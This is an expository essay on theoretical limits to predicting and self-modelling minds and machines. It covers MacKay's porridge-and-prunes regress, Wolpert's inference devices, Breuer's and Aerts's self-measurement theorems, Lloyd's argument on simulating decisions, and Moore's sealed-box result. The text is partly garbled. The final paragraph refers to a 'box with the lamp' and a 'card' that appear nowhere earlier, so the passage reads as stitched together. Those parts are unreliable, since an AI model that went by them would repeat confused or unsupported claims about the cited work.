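The brain scientist Donald MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, applied Popper's point to people. Suppose you are about to choose between porridge and prunes, and an observer knows the exact state of your brain and everything that could influence it. MacKay accepts that if your brain is deterministic, the observer can predict your choice, as long as he doesn't tell you the prediction. If he shows it to you, reading it changes your brain, so he has to revise the prediction to allow for that change, then revise it again to allow for the effect of the revision, and so on without end.

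The regress is not always a problem, however. Suppose that a woman's breathing rate is 12 breaths a minute plus a quarter of the rate she reads in a forecast. If the forecast is 12, she breathes 15 times a minute. If the observer corrects the forecast to 15, she breathes 15.75 times, and correcting it again to 15.75 gives 15.94. The forecasts approach 16, which is exactly right because 12 + 16/4 = 16. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, accepts that a scientist could find such a forecast for breathing, but he thinks choices are different.

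They are different only for some people. The observer can simulate the woman reading a note that predicts porridge, then simulate her reading one that predicts prunes. There are four possible results. She eats porridge in both cases, eats prunes in both cases, does what the note predicts, or does the opposite. Only the last result leaves no correct note. In the other three, the observer needs only two simulations, not an endless series, to find a note that will come true.

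A forecast that gives probabilities can be correct even for a contrary person. Suppose her chance of eating porridge falls linearly from 90% when the note puts it at 0% to 10% when the note puts it at 100%. A note that gives porridge a 50% chance is then correct, though not very useful. If her response jumps instead, so that she eats prunes whenever the note puts porridge at 50% or more and porridge otherwise, no percentage is correct.

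MacKay concluded that if you would make a prediction false by believing it, the prediction isn't simply true, even if the observer is right to believe it. But a statement can be true even if announcing it would make it false. "Nobody has spoken in this room today" may be true until somebody says it aloud. Similarly, the observer's hidden prediction that the woman will eat prunes is true if she eats them, whatever she would have done after reading it. MacKay identified a limit on which true predictions she can act on.

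### Two machines that predict each other

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the mathematician and physicist David Wolpert proved a more general result that does not depend on the laws of physics. It applies to "inference devices", which include instruments, computers and people with notebooks. Each device has a setup, which fixes the question, and ends by answering yes or no. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "does it have this value?"

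No device can infer its own answer, because that would require a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to "is your answer to this question no?", and both yes and no are wrong. Anyone else can listen to the device's answer and correctly say whether it was no.

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose devices A and B could infer each other. To answer "is B's answer yes?", A would need a setup at which its answer always matched B's. To answer "is A's answer no?", B would need a setup at which its answer was always the opposite of A's. These two setups could occur together, and the answers would then have to be both the same and different.

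This holds for machines of any speed, and even for machines that solve the halting problem. For the same reason, no device inside the universe can answer every question about the future, even if the universe is deterministic. Wolpert says this shows that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense" to think that complete knowledge of the present would reveal the future.

The sense is limited because the questions that cause trouble are about the devices' own answers. Two psychologists can still each predict what the other will have for breakfast. Wolpert also shows that for every quantity, there is a mathematically possible device that infers it. A question that one device cannot answer may therefore be easy for another.

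### Holding a complete copy

A program can include its own full text, because the text is usually much smaller than the memory the program uses. It is harder for a machine to hold a complete record of its own current state. If a machine with five bits of memory uses three of them to record the state of the whole machine, the record has only 8 possible values for the machine's 32 possible states. Each value has to stand for four states on average, and the record doesn't distinguish between them.

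Thomas Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not they involve chance. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, explains that this is because the observer has fewer independent variables than the whole system. Some different states of the whole therefore leave the observer in exactly the same state.

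If describing the strengths of a brain's synapses takes 10^15 bits, and a tenth of the synapses held a model of them all, each state of the model would have to represent an average of 2 to the power 9 × 10^14 states of all the synapses. A bigger brain would not help, because it would have more synapses to describe.

The shortage of memory is a separate problem from the disturbance that measurement causes, and it would remain even if that disturbance were zero. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) points out that the disturbance can in principle be arbitrarily small in classical physics, whereas quantum physics sets a minimum.

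Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, proves that if an observer can correctly detect some definite property of itself in every state it could be in, it cannot also detect with perfect reliability that it is doing so. The proof resembles Gödel's. An observer could still be right about itself nearly all the time. A second observer could check the first, but could not check itself in the same way.

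In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) reach a similar conclusion for interacting quantum systems. They prove that adding a part that monitors the other parts cannot give a system a complete model of itself. They infer that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", which goes too far, because a woman with a very incomplete model of herself can still know that she is left-handed without having made it up.

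### Running the copy faster

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd argues that predicting a decision is generally no quicker than making it. He assumes that a Turing machine, possibly one that uses randomness or quantum effects, can simulate the physics of decision-making. If there is no time limit on decisions, the halting problem implies that no general method can predict, for every decision-maker, whether it will reach a decision or what that decision will be.

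Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers decision-makers that must answer within a set number of steps, with silence counting as "no". Their decisions can then be computed, but the time hierarchy theorem implies that any method for predicting all of these decision-makers must take more steps than they do for some decisions. The same applies when a decision-maker can simulate any other and answers questions about itself. Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", and thinks this is why people feel that their choices are free.

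That leaves many decisions easy to predict, and Lloyd gives an example. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and then always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order before he did, and he could have known too by remembering his previous lunches. The example suggests that Lloyd is wrong when he writes that anyone who wants to predict a decision must put in at least as much effort as the person making it.

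The time hierarchy theorem is also about the number of steps in a computation, not the number of seconds. A computer that simulated a woman accurately at ten times her speed would take six seconds to reach a decision that takes her a minute. Whether anyone can build such a computer is an engineering question. Lloyd himself imagines a simulation that shows you your hard-won decision before you have made it, and finds the prospect demoralising.

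So she may be unable to predict her own choice before she makes it using only her own neurons, but a theorem about general methods doesn't rule out someone else's computer doing so. If the computer shows her its prediction, though, the problem with porridge and prunes returns, no matter how fast the computer is.

### One person, many people and a larger machine

A limit on self-knowledge gives no reason to think that anything uncomputable happens in the brain. A brain might follow computable laws throughout and still be unable to hold a description of its own state, just as a person could be a machine without being able to find out which machine. Summing up these results by saying that the brain is too complicated to understand itself confuses what a brain computes with what anyone can know about it.

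A description doesn't have to fit in one person's head either. The 10^15 bits for the synapses come to about 125 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of large hard disks. Different people could measure different regions, check one another's work and write the program, just as engineers build an airliner though none of them knows every part. The woman could look up any detail of her brain as it was yesterday, but she couldn't hold it all in mind at once, and the record would always be slightly out of date.

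The larger system has the same limit. A community can't keep a complete and current record of itself that includes the record, and if it adds another computer, the enlarged system has the same problem. But to model one brain, people need a system larger than a brain, not one that contains a model of everything.

Fields and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty, because their theorem also applies to observers outside the system. It extends a result by Edward Moore, who proved that no finite series of tests on a sealed box can establish what the box does in every case. A box that has output "yes" a thousand times may be counting its outputs, and may output "no" next time. Opening the box gives much better evidence, but not certainty. Every model in science has this uncertainty, which has not prevented accurate models of planets or circuits.

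Even the box with the lamp is easy to simulate. A one-line program that takes the word on the card and returns the opposite is right every time. A simulation of a contrary woman would likewise show her choosing prunes after reading "porridge" and porridge after reading "prunes". No note shown to her could correctly predict her choice, and an accurate simulation would reproduce that too.
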